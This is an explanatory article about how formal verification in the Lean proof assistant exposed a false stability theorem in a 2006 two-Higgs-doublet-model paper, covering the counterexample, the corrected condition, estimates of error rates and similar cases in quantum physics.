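# Formal verification as peer review for physics: the debate after the 2026 University of Bath finding

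## What was found in March 2026, and what did people conclude from it?

Formal verification means checking by computer that a conclusion follows logically from stated definitions and assumptions. Chip makers have long relied on it, and a growing number of mathematicians have adopted it over the past decade, but physicists have mostly done without it. In March 2026 Joseph Tooby-Smith, a physicist at the University of Bath, reported that formal verification had exposed an error in a peer-reviewed and widely cited particle physics paper from 2006. The paper's main theorem, which concerns the stability of a model with two Higgs fields, is false.

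The model, known as the two Higgs doublet model (2HDM), is a modest extension of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known elementary particles. The Standard Model has one Higgs field, a "doublet" of two complex components, through which other elementary particles acquire mass. The 2HDM has two such doublets. Theorists care about it partly because supersymmetry, a long-studied proposal for physics beyond the Standard Model, requires a second doublet. For a given choice of parameters, a function called the potential gives the energy for every possible value of the two fields. The potential is stable if the energy never drops below some fixed value. If it is not stable, there is no state of lowest energy, and the parameters cannot describe a real vacuum.

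Markos Maniatis, Andreas von Manteuffel, Otto Nachtmann and Felix Nagel published a compact test for whether a potential is stable in the *European Physical Journal C* in 2006. They took the test to be necessary and sufficient, but it is only necessary. Every stable potential passes, but some unstable ones do too.

### What a referee does

When a physicist submits a paper to a journal, an editor asks one or more specialists, called referees, for a written opinion on whether the paper is new, important and correct. The authors then revise the paper or answer the objections. Referees usually work unpaid and anonymously, in time they would otherwise spend on their own research. By custom, how they check correctness is largely up to them. For a theoretical paper, most referees follow the argument, rework any step that looks doubtful, and check the result against cases that have already been solved,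 but few rederive every equation.

The 2006 paper applied its general results to two potentials from the earlier literature, one of them from the minimal supersymmetric version of the Standard Model, and recovered what physicists already knew about both. A referee would reasonably count that in the paper's favor. But the theorem covers every 2HDM potential, and agreement on two special families is little evidence that it holds for the rest.

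Checking continues after publication, at least in principle. *Trust Is a Tree* (2026), a 4gravitons blog post from the month of the Bath finding, describes the working assumption that a scientist can probably check the logic behind every claim within their specialty, and trusts colleagues' work because enough people try. In practice, people look hardest at results that surprise them. Howlett (2026), in *Physicist says splashy new cosmology study made 'elemental' mistake*, describes a *Nature* paper from that summer which argued that matter is spread less evenly across multibillion-light-year distances than cosmologists had thought. Till Sawala, a cosmologist at the University of Helsinki, suspected a mistake as soon as he heard the news, because the claim contradicted decades of consensus. About two weeks later, a preprint (a paper made public before peer review) argued that the result is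 wrong. Nobody had a comparable reason to suspect the 2006 theorem, because it agreed with earlier results and physicists could apply it without reading the proof.

### What a proof assistant does

Tooby-Smith used Lean, a proof assistant, or interactive theorem prover. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs, and the computer accepts only valid proofs. Leonardo de Moura released it in 2013. Older proof assistants such as Coq and Isabelle do the same job, but none has become as widely used, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*.

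To formalize an argument is to rewrite it in such a language. The author first writes the definitions, which in physics means spelling out what a Higgs doublet or a potential is in terms of numbers, vectors and functions, and then the statement to prove and its proof. Authors rarely write the proof out in full. They give short commands, called tactics, to do things like rearrange an inequality or apply an earlier result, and Lean uses these to assemble a complete proof in very small steps. A small core program, the kernel, checks each step against the rules of the logic. It makes this final check no matter who or what produced the proof, so a faulty tactic normally gets the proof rejected and does not let a false theorem through. When a step does not follow, Lean displays what remains to be proved. Physics papers rely a fair amount on phrases like "clearly" or "one easily sees", which have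 no equivalent in Lean.

Formalization would be very slow if everyone started from nothing, so people build on Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and proved theorems. In June 2025, for example, the Simons Foundation brought 57 early-career researchers to New York for two weeks, and they spent some of that time finishing a formal proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among larger numbers. The theorem was already well established, but the work added lemmas, or intermediate results, to the library, so later users don't have to prove them again.

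Physlib is the corresponding library for physics. It began as HepLean, a project for high-energy physics, and became PhysLean when its scope widened. According to its project page (Physlib, 2024), PhysLean merged with a separate library for quantum information to form Physlib. Tooby-Smith is one of its maintainers.

A single statement from the Bath work, without its proof, gives an idea of what the code looks like:

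```lean
lemma stabilityCounterExample_not_potentialIsStable :
    ¬ PotentialIsStable .stabilityCounterExample := by ...
```

The word `lemma` introduces a statement that comes with a proof, and the long name after it is a label for later use. The claim follows the colon. The sign `¬` means "not". `PotentialIsStable`, defined earlier in the code, holds when the potential never goes below some fixed number, whatever values the two Higgs fields take. `stabilityCounterExample` is one particular potential, with a definite number for each of its parameters. The line therefore states that this potential is not stable. The tactics that prove it come after `:= by`, here cut to three dots. Once the kernel has accepted them, a reader who trusts the kernel need not read them. The reader must still read the definitions, because Lean cannot check whether `PotentialIsStable` matches what physicists mean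 by stability. This match is usually called faithfulness, and only a person who knows the physics can judge it.

A formal proof that a potential is stable covers every value the fields can take, whereas the numerical simulations physicists already use check only a sample. A physicist could compute the energy at a million field values and look for a direction in which it keeps falling. Finding one would be good evidence that the potential is unstable, but finding none would not prove it stable, because the fields can take infinitely many other values.

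Computer algebra systems such as Mathematica come closer, since they manipulate formulas exactly. They can expand a product or solve an equation far more reliably than a person can. But the user still has to check the logic connecting the formulas, such as whether a condition that every stable potential meets is also enough to guarantee stability. The 2006 error was a logical one, in the claim that two conditions are equivalent. A physicist could have used software to confirm many of the equations without testing that claim.

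A chatbot that reads a paper reports on it in ordinary prose, and whoever receives the report has to judge it much as they would judge a referee's letter. If the AI system writes its argument in Lean instead, the kernel checks that argument as it would anyone else's. Tooby-Smith (2025), in *PhysLean*, the abstract of a talk he gave three months before the preprint, lists this among the project's benefits: physicists could work with AI while staying safe from "(certain)" hallucinations. The qualifier is needed because the kernel will reject an invented proof step but won't catch a badly chosen definition.

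### How the error came to light

Tooby-Smith had recently moved to Bath. According to a student's account, Imperial College London's *How I Ended Up Talking Physics with a Theorem Prover*, he was due to start there as an assistant professor in September 2025 and planned to build a research group around PhysLean. The 2HDM was a routine addition to the library. He chose the 2006 paper as his guide because it looked easy to formalize and was likely to be right.

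Lean accepted a restatement of the stability question in terms of a few real variables and a proof that every stable potential meets the central condition of the 2006 argument. It did not accept a proof of the converse, that every potential meeting the condition is stable.

A failed step in Lean does not by itself show that the paper contains an error. The library may lack a lemma, or the person writing the proof may have missed the right idea. Tooby-Smith needed a counterexample to show that the paper was wrong, and he found a potential that meets the condition but whose energy falls without limit. He remarks that many readers would naively take it to be stable. He then proved in Lean that the potential meets the condition and is unstable, so his refutation was checked in the same way as the rest of the work.

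One step of the argument was not formalized. Tooby-Smith used Lean to refute an intermediate condition, and the main theorem of the 2006 paper is a reworking of that condition. He explains in words that the theorem is therefore false too, but he left out a formal proof of this because he thought it would add little. That seems fair, since a specialist can compare the two on paper. However, the natural summary, "Lean showed the theorem to be false", is slightly stronger than what the kernel checked.

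The formalization made no extensive use of AI, although AI systems were by then writing a good deal of Lean code, some of it for the same library. In *EPR paradox formalization*, posted to the library's discussion forum on 24 December 2025, Zustand (2025) reported that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had formalized the EPR paradox, a famous 1935 argument about the completeness of quantum mechanics. Zustand planned to trace the reasoning by hand before submitting the code. Tooby-Smith replied that AI-generated contributions also have to fit the library's style and yield results that people can reuse in other areas. The Higgs result, by contrast, came from a physicist working through a paper and getting stuck. It therefore helps show what formalization can catch, but provides little evidence of how well an AI system would have done.

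The preprint appeared on 9 March 2026, with the words "identifying an error in the literature" in its title. Particle physicists noticed quickly. The University of Granada's *Journal Club* (2026) scheduled Renato Fonseca to present it on 16 March. The session notice quotes the opening of the abstract, which credits the 2006 authors with using "the best methods and techniques available at the time". By this account, the standard has since risen because Mathlib and Physlib now make a stricter check practical. A revised version of the preprint followed in April.

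### The response

To the best of Tooby-Smith's knowledge, this was the first non-trivial error in a physics paper found through formalization. It was also in one of the first papers anyone had tried to formalize, and he called the question of how many others would fail the same scrutiny an uncomfortable one. One case cannot establish an error rate, but this one is harder to dismiss because the paper chosen had looked safe. He proposed that formal verification become the "gold standard" for physics. He has a stake in this as a maintainer of the library that such a standard would need, but anyone can check the counterexample by running the code.

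The *European Physical Journal C*, which had published the original paper in 2006, also published the formal response to the finding. The *Correction* (2026) has the same title as the 2006 article and comes from the Institute for Theoretical Physics in Heidelberg, where the four authors worked when they wrote the article. The journal received the correction on 16 April, 38 days after the preprint, so the preprint very likely prompted it. The journal accepted it on 15 June and put it online on 6 July, just under four months after the error became public. The correction amends the paper and leaves it in the literature, whereas a retraction would have withdrawn it.

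A similar experience had been a turning point for some mathematicians. According to Nautilus, the Fields Medal winner Vladimir Voevodsky confirmed an error in one of his own papers a quarter of a century after making it. He added a warning to his list of publications that Carlos Simpson had shown the main theorem to be false. It was the second error found in his published work, and the experience helped turn him into a leading advocate of proof assistants. In his case, a human reader found the mistake, and he became interested in computers afterwards.

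A closer parallel dates from 2024. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, leads a project to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is larger than 2. In *Article "Mathematicians found – and fixed – an error in a 60-year-old proof"*, Wheeler (2024) shared a summary of the *New Scientist* report with a mailing list. While translating older proofs for the project, mathematicians found an error in one that underlies a widely used branch of mathematics. As with the Higgs paper, nobody was looking for mistakes, and the error turned up because a step that human readers had accepted failed Lean's check. The mathematicians were able to fix their proof, but the 2006 theorem cannot be rescued as it stood because the statement itself is false. Tooby-Smith instead offered a correct but less convenient condition.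 Whether a simpler one exists is an open problem, and he has invited others to work on it.

Discussion of the finding soon turned to peer review. If a person can find such an error while adding to a library, a journal might look for errors deliberately and use AI for the laborious part. This had become more plausible over the previous few years. Scientific American has reported that Gauss, a system built by the company Math, Inc., turned a research paper on the densest packing of spheres in 24 dimensions into about 120,000 lines of Lean, and that the company's systems can detect and correct minor errors in papers. However, those were mathematics papers in an area where the library already contained the necessary groundwork. A member of the company acknowledged that many areas still lack it.

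A further difficulty is that most results in theoretical physics are not theorems and rest on arguments that the community trusts, as Douglas (2026) points out in *Axioms for physical reasoning*. The 2HDM paper was unusual in having a theorem, with a precise statement that could turn out to be false. Even when physicists produce a formal proof, they may disagree about how much it covers. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, discusses a Lean proof in his blog post *Formalization of QFT?*. It shows that the simplest quantum field theory, a free field without interactions, satisfies a set of axioms, and Woit questions whether that amounts to formalizing quantum field theory.

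Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University who has edited a journal, told the Simons Foundation that editors ask whether a paper is correct and, separately, whether it is interesting. Lean cannot show whether a paper is interesting, since it will certify even a trivial statement such as 17 plus 18 equals 35.

The episode left physicists with one corrected paper and several open questions. How many other published results would fail in the same way, and would it matter to the physics if they did? How much of an ordinary paper, with its approximations and appeals to intuition, can anyone write in Lean? When the kernel accepts a result, what has a reader learned about nature? And if journals wanted such checks, would authors, referees or an AI system do the work?

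## What exactly was wrong in the 2006 Higgs paper?

The error is in one step of the argument. The 2006 paper uses a condition which guarantees that, for any fixed mixture of the two Higgs fields, the energy stays above some lower limit however strong the fields become. It then concludes that the energy has a lower limit overall. But each mixture has its own limit, and for some potentials these limits can be arbitrarily low, so no single limit holds for all mixtures.

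### Why a potential needs a lower limit

A model has no vacuum if its potential has no lower limit. The 2006 analysis is classical, so it leaves out quantum corrections to the potential. The physicist Kurt Symanzik asked whether a consistent quantum theory requires stability at this classical level. *Stability and Symmetry Breaking in the General Two-Higgs-Doublet Model* cites an early answer that it does.

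Stability is easy to check with a single doublet Φ. The Standard Model potential is V = μ|Φ|² + λ|Φ|⁴, where |Φ|² is the sum of the squared sizes of the two components, and μ and λ are numbers. For strong fields the quartic term, λ|Φ|⁴, outweighs the quadratic term, μ|Φ|², so the potential is stable if λ is positive and unstable if λ is negative.

With two doublets, Φ₁ and Φ₂, the potential still has a quadratic part V₂ and a quartic part V₄, but each has more terms:

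V₂ = m₁₁²|Φ₁|² + m₂₂²|Φ₂|² − 2 Re(m₁₂² Φ₁†Φ₂)

V₄ = ½λ₁|Φ₁|⁴ + ½λ₂|Φ₂|⁴ + λ₃|Φ₁|²|Φ₂|² + λ₄|Φ₁†Φ₂|² + Re[λ₅(Φ₁†Φ₂)²] + 2 Re[(λ₆|Φ₁|² + λ₇|Φ₂|²) Φ₁†Φ₂]

Φ₁†Φ₂ is the inner product of the doublets, a complex number that measures how closely they are aligned, and Re denotes the real part. Six of the parameters are real and four (m₁₂², λ₅, λ₆ and λ₇) are complex, giving 14 real numbers in total, four in V₂ and ten in V₄. Some terms can be negative, and whether the others outweigh them depends on all the parameters together.

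Theorists who explore such a model try out many parameter sets and want to discard the unstable ones early. Searching for the minimum of V numerically each time is slow and inconclusive, so a formula in the parameters alone is much more convenient. Models with three doublets lack one in the general case, where the quartic part has 45 real couplings and nobody has found conditions on them that are both necessary and sufficient. For a symmetric version with 13 couplings, Jurčiukonis, Lavoura and Milagre (*Assessing boundedness from below in the ℤ₂ × ℤ₂-symmetric three-Higgs-doublet model*, 2026) wrote a program that applies more necessary conditions the more accuracy the user wants and the longer they are willing to wait. They also trained a neural network to sort stable from unstable potentials, with an accuracy close to 99.9%.

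Jurčiukonis and colleagues point out that theorists who rely on a sufficient but not necessary condition for stability throw away stable potentials that might be interesting, while a necessary but not sufficient condition lets some unstable potentials through. They knowingly accepted the second risk, whereas users of the 2006 theorem had no reason to think they were taking it.

### From two doublets to a direction

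Two doublets contain eight real numbers, but the potential depends on only four combinations of them. Together these form the Gram vector K:

- K₀ = |Φ₁|² + |Φ₂|²
- K₁ = 2 Re(Φ₁†Φ₂)
- K₂ = 2 Im(Φ₁†Φ₂)
- K₃ = |Φ₁|² − |Φ₂|²

Im denotes the imaginary part. K₀ measures the overall strength of the fields and cannot be negative. The other three describe how the doublets compare with each other, and K₀ limits how large they can be. The size of an inner product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths, so K₁² + K₂² is at most 4|Φ₁|²|Φ₂|², which equals K₀² − K₃². Therefore K₁² + K₂² + K₃² ≤ K₀².

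Conversely, any four numbers that obey these two restrictions come from some pair of doublets. Two pairs with the same K differ only by a gauge transformation, a change of description with no physical effect, so K retains everything relevant to stability. *Geometric picture of generalized-CP and Higgs-family transformations in the two-Higgs-doublet model* (2010) credits the 2006 paper, along with earlier work by Nagel, with being the first to use such combinations systematically to study stability in this model.

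When the fields are not both zero, dividing by K₀ separates their strength from their mixture. The direction k = (K₁, K₂, K₃)/K₀ is a vector of length at most 1, so it lies in a solid ball of radius 1. Every term of V₂ is proportional to one component of K, and every term of V₄ to a product of two. The potential therefore takes the form

V = K₀ J₂(k) + K₀² J₄(k)

where J₂ comes from the quadratic terms and J₄ from the quartic terms. J₂ is a constant plus a multiple of each component of k. J₄ can also contain squares and products of the components. For a fixed k, both are just numbers, and V is an ordinary quadratic function of the single variable K₀.

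### Condition C and the missing step

The 2006 argument rests on a condition that Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, labels condition C:

For every k of length at most 1, either J₄(k) > 0, or J₄(k) = 0 and J₂(k) ≥ 0.

Every stable potential must meet this condition. If J₄ is negative for some k, then as K₀ grows with k fixed, the term K₀² J₄ eventually outweighs K₀ J₂, and V falls without limit. If J₄ is zero and J₂ is negative, V equals K₀ J₂, which also falls without limit as K₀ grows.

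The condition looks sufficient as well. For a k with J₄ > 0, completing the square gives

V = J₄ (K₀ + J₂/(2J₄))² − J₂²/(4J₄)

and the squared term is never negative. If J₂ is negative, the lowest value of V in this direction is −J₂²/(4J₄), at K₀ = −J₂/(2J₄). If J₂ is zero or positive, V never drops below zero. And if J₄ is zero, condition C ensures that J₂ is not negative, so V again stays at or above zero. Every direction has a lower limit.

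Maniatis and colleagues go wrong in calling the condition necessary and sufficient for stability. They reason that it is equivalent to V being non-negative as K₀ goes to infinity "in all possible directions". That equivalence is correct, but stability requires a single number that lies below V in all directions, and their argument provides a separate number for each direction. The two claims differ only in the order of "there is" and "for every". For example, for every whole number there is a larger one, but there is no whole number larger than all the others.

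In ordinary prose the two are easy to confuse. Lean's user has to commit to an order. The heart of the definition in the Bath code reads:

```lean
∃ c : ℝ, ∀ H : TwoHiggsDoublet, c ≤ potential P H
```

The sign ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". To prove that a potential is stable, the user must first name a single c that works for every pair of doublets H, but Condition C includes no method for choosing c.

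A gap of this kind is often harmless. The ball of directions includes its surface, and a continuous function on such a region always reaches a lowest value. If J₄ is positive throughout the ball, the lower limit varies continuously with k, and the lowest of these limits holds for the whole potential. If J₄ vanishes at some k where J₂ is positive, J₂ is also positive at nearby directions, so V cannot drop below zero there. Trouble can arise only around a direction where J₄ and J₂ are both zero, which physicists call the marginal case. There the expression J₂²/(4J₄) becomes 0/0, and nearby it may grow without bound.

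### A potential that passes and has no lower limit

Tooby-Smith's counterexample has m₁₁² = m₂₂² = 0, m₁₂² = i, λ₁ to λ₅ all equal to 2, and λ₆ = λ₇ = −2. With these values the long formula shrinks to

V = 2 Im(Φ₁†Φ₂) + |Φ₁ − Φ₂|⁴

The quartic term is never negative, and it vanishes only when the two doublets are equal. In that case Φ₁†Φ₂ is a real number, so the quadratic term vanishes too.

In terms of the direction, J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². Condition C holds, since J₄ is never negative and is zero only at k₁ = 1. If a vector of length at most 1 has k₁ = 1, its other components are all zero, so J₂ = k₂ = 0, which the condition allows.

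To see that the energy has no lower limit, consider directions close to this one. Let e be a small positive number, and take k₁ = 1 − e, k₂ = −√(2e − e²) and k₃ = 0. The squares of the components add up to exactly 1, so these directions lie on the surface of the ball. Along them J₂ = −√(2e − e²) and J₄ = e². The lowest value of V for a given e is then

V = −J₂²/(4J₄) = −(2e − e²)/(4e²) = −(2 − e)/(4e)

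| e | k₁ | k₂ | K₀ at the lowest point | Lowest V in this direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.436 | 21.8 | −4.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.141 | 705 | −49.75 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | −0.0447 | 22,355 | −499.75 |

Each time e shrinks by a factor of ten, the lowest energy becomes roughly ten times more negative. Because e can be arbitrarily small, the energy has no lower limit and the potential is unstable.

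Along this path, the two doublets have equal length and differ only by a phase, a rotation by some angle θ in the complex plane. For small θ, the quadratic term contributes about −K₀θ to V and the quartic term about K₀²θ⁴/4. The quartic term shrinks much faster as θ decreases, so at small angles the fields can become very strong before it outweighs the quadratic term. With K₀ = 2/θ³, for example, V is about −1/θ².

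If the angle stays fixed, the quartic term eventually dominates. At e = 0.01, the energy falls until K₀ is about 705, then rises, and becomes positive at about 1,411. A physicist who checked any number of directions one by one would see the same pattern and could reasonably conclude that the potential is stable. The energy falls forever only along a curved path, where the direction changes as the fields grow.

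The field values printed in the preprint appear to have one sign flipped and the definition of an angle inverted, which makes both terms of V positive. But Lean checks the code, not the preprint's text, and the path above independently confirms the instability.

### Applying Theorem 1 to the counterexample

Condition C still concerns infinitely many directions. Theorem 1, the main theorem of the 2006 paper, turns it into a finite procedure. The lowest value of J₄ must occur at a stationary point, where a small step within the ball, or along its surface, leaves J₄ unchanged to first order. Maniatis and colleagues label these points by a number u and show that at most ten values of u matter. A function f(u) gives the value of J₄ at the corresponding points. A second function, g(u), is used to find the lowest value of J₂ at the points where J₄ is zero.

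The potential is stable if f is positive at all the selected values and unstable if f is negative at any of them. If f is zero at some values and positive at the rest, stability depends on J₂ at the values where f is zero. Under the original theorem, the potential is stable in a weak sense if J₂ is positive at all of these values and unstable if J₂ is negative at any of them. The theorem's false clause is that the potential has "marginal stability" in the remaining case, where J₂ reaches zero but is never negative.

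For the counterexample, f(u) = u + 1 − 1/(1 − u), and the recipe gives only two values, u = 0 and u = 2. At u = 2 the function equals 4, which is the value of J₄ at k₁ = −1. At u = 0 it equals zero, which is the value of J₄ at k₁ = 1, where J₂ is also zero. By the original theorem, the potential would be marginally stable, but its energy has no lower limit. Tooby-Smith did not formalize this step, which takes only a few lines by hand.

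### A condition that works

The repair is to require the single number from the start. Tooby-Smith proved in Lean that a potential is stable exactly when it meets the following condition:

There is a number c ≥ 0 such that, for every k of length at most 1, J₄(k) ≥ 0 and, wherever J₂(k) < 0, J₂(k)² ≤ 4c J₄(k).

The last inequality comes from completing the square. It keeps −J₂²/(4J₄), the lowest energy in a direction where J₂ is negative, at or above −c, so the whole potential is also bounded below by −c. The inequality implies condition C, because where J₄ is zero it cannot hold for a negative J₂.

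The counterexample fails because no single c is large enough. Along the path above, J₂²/(4J₄) equals (2 − e)/(4e), which grows without bound as e approaches 0. For example, c would have to be at least 49.75 to cover e = 0.01 and at least 499.75 to cover e = 0.001.

A small change to the potential makes it stable, though condition C holds both before and after. If J₂ is still k₂ but J₄ is 1 − k₁ instead of (1 − k₁)², both functions still vanish together at k₁ = 1, and condition C still holds. But k₂² is at most 1 − k₁², which equals (1 − k₁)(1 + k₁) and is therefore at most 2(1 − k₁). So J₂² ≤ 2J₄ everywhere, c = ½ is large enough, and the energy never drops below −½. J₂ and J₄ have the same signs and zeros in both potentials. The original is unstable because its J₄ approaches zero too quickly compared with J₂², which condition C does not test.

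The correct condition is harder to use than condition C. Tooby-Smith compares the versions by what a person has to check. The definition of stability requires one c that works for all values of four complex numbers, the components of the doublets. The Gram vector reduces these to four real numbers, and the correct condition reduces them to three because K₀ has dropped out. Condition C would have removed c as well, so a theorist could have tested each direction separately. In the correct condition, the same c must work for every direction, so separate tests are not enough.

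Maniatis, von Manteuffel and colleagues have since revised their paper and added an equivalent inequality for the marginal case, with one constant in place of 4c. Their amended Theorem 1 no longer settles that case, so when the recipe gives zero for both functions, the user has to check separately whether a suitable constant exists.

### How far the error reaches

The rest of the theorem's classification still holds, and only marginal potentials need the extra inequality. Using the reasoning about continuous functions given above, the revised text includes full proofs for potentials that are stable in the strong sense, where J₄ is positive everywhere, and in the weak sense, where J₂ is positive wherever J₄ is zero.

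Such potentials are rare in practice because they require an exact equality between parameters. Adding a small positive number δ to J₄ in the counterexample makes the potential stable in the strong sense, with a lower limit of roughly −1/(4√δ). Subtracting δ makes J₄ negative at k₁ = 1, so the potential is unstable. The original theorem gives the right answer in both cases. A computer scan that draws parameters at random will almost never land exactly on the boundary between these cases, but a theorist who imposes a symmetry or sets several parameters to zero might.

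Both worked examples in the 2006 paper avoid the problem. For a potential proposed by Gunion and colleagues, the authors derive the conditions for strong stability. The other example is the minimal supersymmetric model, in which J₄ vanishes on a circle of directions, so the quadratic terms have to provide the stability. The theorem gives the known requirement that one mass parameter be strictly smaller than a combination of the others, which makes J₂ positive around the circle. If the two sides are equal, the potential is marginal, but a short calculation shows that J₂² stays below a fixed multiple of J₄ wherever J₂ is negative, so the potential is still stable. Even a referee who had tested the false clause on this model would therefore have found no error.

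Supersymmetry also explains why the 2006 paper considers directions with J₄ = 0. Many theorists avoid them by requiring the quartic part to be positive for all nonzero fields. The quadratic part then cannot affect stability, and Tooby-Smith notes that the error does not affect their conclusions. Jurčiukonis and colleagues take this approach for three doublets. They say in a footnote that if V₄ may be zero, V₂ must also not be negative there. They call this potentially "tricky", cite the Bath preprint, and choose the stricter rule. The footnote's condition is necessary, but treating it as sufficient would repeat the mistake of condition C, since in the counterexample V₂ vanishes wherever V₄ does and the potential is still unstable. However, the stricter rule excludes the supersymmetric potential, whose quartic part vanishes in some directions.

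The later sections of the 2006 paper locate the minimum of the potential and work out when it gives the known particles their masses. The revised text limits those sections to potentials that are stable in the strong or weak sense. Maniatis and Nachtmann (2015), in *Stability and symmetry breaking in the general n-Higgs-doublet model*, extended the program to any number of doublets. The distinction between separate limits and a common one also matters there, because such a model reduces to the 2HDM when all but two of the doublets are zero. If the energy has no lower limit in that special case, it has none in the full model.

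Tooby-Smith does not expect a large effect on later results. This judgment is based on how physicists usually apply such conditions, and the preprint reports no survey of the papers that cite the theorem, but it seems sound because the marginal case is so narrow. There is also a physical reason to expect little damage, since quantum corrections generally change the conditions for stability, as the 2006 authors point out. A potential exactly on the classical boundary would therefore need further study even if the theorem had been right.

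## How common are such errors in physics papers?

The 2006 error probably did little damage, but it raises the question of how many other papers contain similar errors. Tooby-Smith notes that the paper was one of the first to be formally checked, and was picked partly because its mathematical style made a mistake less likely. Since its main theorem was still false, he expects papers chosen with less care to contain errors at least as often. He calls this a "worrying extrapolation" and does not estimate an error rate.

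### One error in how many papers?

Estimating an error rate requires knowing how many papers people had tried to formalize, and "one of the first" doesn't give that number. Suppose, hypothetically, that physicists had formalized five research papers and found a false main theorem in one. Let r be the share of all such papers with a false main theorem, and assume beforehand that every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible (a uniform prior). The chance that one particular paper fails and the other four pass is r(1 − r)⁴. Weighting each value of r by this expression gives a mean of 2/7, or 29%, and a 95% interval from about 4% to 64%.

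With one error in a different number of papers, the same method gives very different answers:

| Papers tried (hypothetical) | Mean error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 16% to 99% |
| 5 | 29% | 4% to 64% |
| 20 | 9% | 1% to 24% |
| 100 | 2% | 0.2% to 5% |

With so few papers, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. Five papers without errors would still give a mean of 14%.

The calculation also assumes that someone drew the papers at random and would have announced the result either way. In practice, errors get far more attention than successful verifications. If 2% of papers have a false main theorem and 50 groups formalize one paper each, the chance that at least one group finds an error is 64%. A group that finds one writes a preprint with the error in its title, while the others add code to a library and few outsiders hear of it. Anyone who estimated the error rate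 from the famous cases would therefore greatly overestimate it.

The mathematical character of the 2006 paper makes errors less likely in one way and more likely in another. Authors who state theorems probably take more care over logic, as Tooby-Smith assumed. But a theorem about every 2HDM potential is false if it fails for a single one, however unusual. A paper that estimates a quantity to within ten percent makes no such universal claim, so a single unusual case is less likely to make it false.

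The Bath case is evidence against very low error rates. If only one paper in a thousand had a false main theorem, checking 50 papers would have about a 5% chance of finding one, and checking five would have about a 0.5% chance. But the case does little to distinguish a rate of 2% from one of 30%.

### What other formalizations of physics found

Most formalized physics is well established. *HepLean* (Tooby-Smith, 2024) covers the matrices that describe how quarks mix, a consistency condition on particle charges, and some Higgs physics. *Formalizing chemical physics using the Lean theorem prover* treats the Langmuir and BET theories of how gases stick to surfaces. Whether to count such work when calculating an error rate is a matter of choice. One reason to exclude it is that scientists have used these theories for generations, and a formalizer who dislikes one derivation can look for another.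 Including it lowers the error rate, but excluding it leaves very few attempts to count.

The Bath error may not be the first of its kind. Bordg, Lachnitt and He built a library of quantum computing results in the proof assistant Isabelle. Their 2020 paper, *Certified Quantum Computation in Isabelle/HOL*, reports an "unexpected outcome" concerning a 1999 paper in *Physical Review Letters* by Eisert, Wilkens and Lewenstein, who helped found quantum game theory.

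That paper describes a quantum version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the ordinary game, two players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. In the quantum version, the players act on a pair of entangled particles. Eisert and colleagues wrote that if one player, Alice, may use quantum moves and the other, Bob, only classical ones, a "miracle move" guarantees Alice at least 3 points.

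Bordg and He (2019), in *Comment on "Quantum Games and Quantum Strategies"*, gave a counterexample. Bob's classical moves vary continuously with an angle θ, from 0° (cooperate) to 180° (defect). With maximal entanglement, Alice's miracle move earns her 3 − 2 sin θ points. She gets 3 if Bob plays either extreme, but both players get 1 if he plays θ = 90°. A 2002 review had repeated the claim with the sign reversed, as 3 + 2 sin θ, and *The Generalized Quantization Schemes for Games and its Application to Quantum Information* (2010) also presents the move as a sure success.

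Trying θ = 90° is enough to expose this error, so Tooby-Smith might not call it non-trivial. Still, it makes a prominent claim false, and later authors repeated that claim. Human readers had found a different error in the same paper much sooner. Benjamin and Hayden (2001), in an earlier comment with the same title, showed that the equilibrium in the paper's central result disappears when both players are allowed every quantum move.

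No second refutation on the scale of the Bath one seems to have appeared by early December 2026. *An Agentic Formalization for Certified Quantum Neural Network Design* (2026), a project in which AI agents drafted the proofs and people were responsible for the statements, led to eight corrections and clarifications, none of which concerned an error in the literature. One involved the usual informal assumption that a certain space is one-dimensional. With four qubits the space has two dimensions, so a formula that depends on the assumption fails.

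### The generalized quantum Stein's lemma

The best-documented error in this part of physics was found without a proof assistant, in a theorem about telling quantum states apart. A physicist receives n quantum systems, which are either n independent copies of a known state ρ or some "free" state, meaning one that counts as easy to prepare. If the resource of interest is entanglement, the free states are the unentangled ones. The physicist can miss ρ when it is there or mistake a free state for ρ. If she accepts a fixed chance of the first mistake, the chance of the second can shrink exponentially as n grows, roughly like e^(−Rn).

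The lemma gives the best possible R:

R = lim (1/n) min D(ρ^⊗n ‖ σ), as n → ∞

Here ρ^⊗n is the n copies, and the minimum is over all free states σ of the n systems. D is the relative entropy, a measure of how easy two states are to distinguish. The original Stein's lemma covers independent copies of two fixed states. The generalization is much harder because the n systems in a free state may be correlated.

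Physicists cared about the result because it supported a "second law" for quantum resources. In thermodynamics, entropy determines which changes are possible. The lemma implied that a single quantity likewise determines how efficiently one quantum resource can be converted into another.

Fernando Brandão and Martin Plenio published a proof of the generalised quantum Stein's lemma in 2010. Over a decade later, a preprint used their method on a related problem, and a reader noticed a mistake in one of its lemmas that led back to Lemma III.9 of the 2010 paper. *On a gap in the proof of the generalised quantum Stein's lemma* (Berta, Brandão and colleagues, 2022) explained the gap. Brandão and Plenio both coauthored it, so they helped to report that their own proof does not work.

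Berta and colleagues also worked out which results depended on the lemma. The general results on reversible conversion, published in *Nature Physics* and *Physical Review Letters* among other places, no longer had a proof. For coherence, one quantum resource, another argument recovered the result in full. A theorem about a measure called squashed entanglement still held after some changes to its proof. Several other results only seemed to rely on the lemma and were unaffected. Whether the lemma was true remained open.

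The repair took two years and at least one unsuccessful attempt. *Generalized quantum Stein's lemma* (Yamasaki and Kuroiwa, January 2024) offered a new proof that relied on a recent bound on how much relative entropy can change between nearby states. Others then found a problem with the bound, and Yamasaki and Kuroiwa added a note that their proof was no longer complete. *Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma and Second Law of Quantum Resource Theories* (Hayashi and Yamasaki, August 2024) proved the lemma with different techniques and two fewer assumptions than in 2010. *A Solution of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma* (Lami, 2025) proved it independently. The lemma had been true all along, and physicists have since extended it, for instance in *A Generalized quantum Stein lemma on von Neumann algebras* (2026).

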